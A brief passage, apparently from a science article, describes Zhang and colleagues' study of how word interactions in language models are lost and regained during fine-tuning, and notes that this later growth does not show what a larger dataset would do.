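Zhang and colleagues have since followed interactions during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a particular task. Early on, often within the first 1,000 training steps, the models mainly lost interactions that involved many words and cancelled one another. As training continued, new interactions of the same kind appeared, and the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data widened. This later growth doesn't show that a larger dataset would have the same effect, because the researchers varied how long the models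 trained, and a model can train for longer by seeing the same data again.
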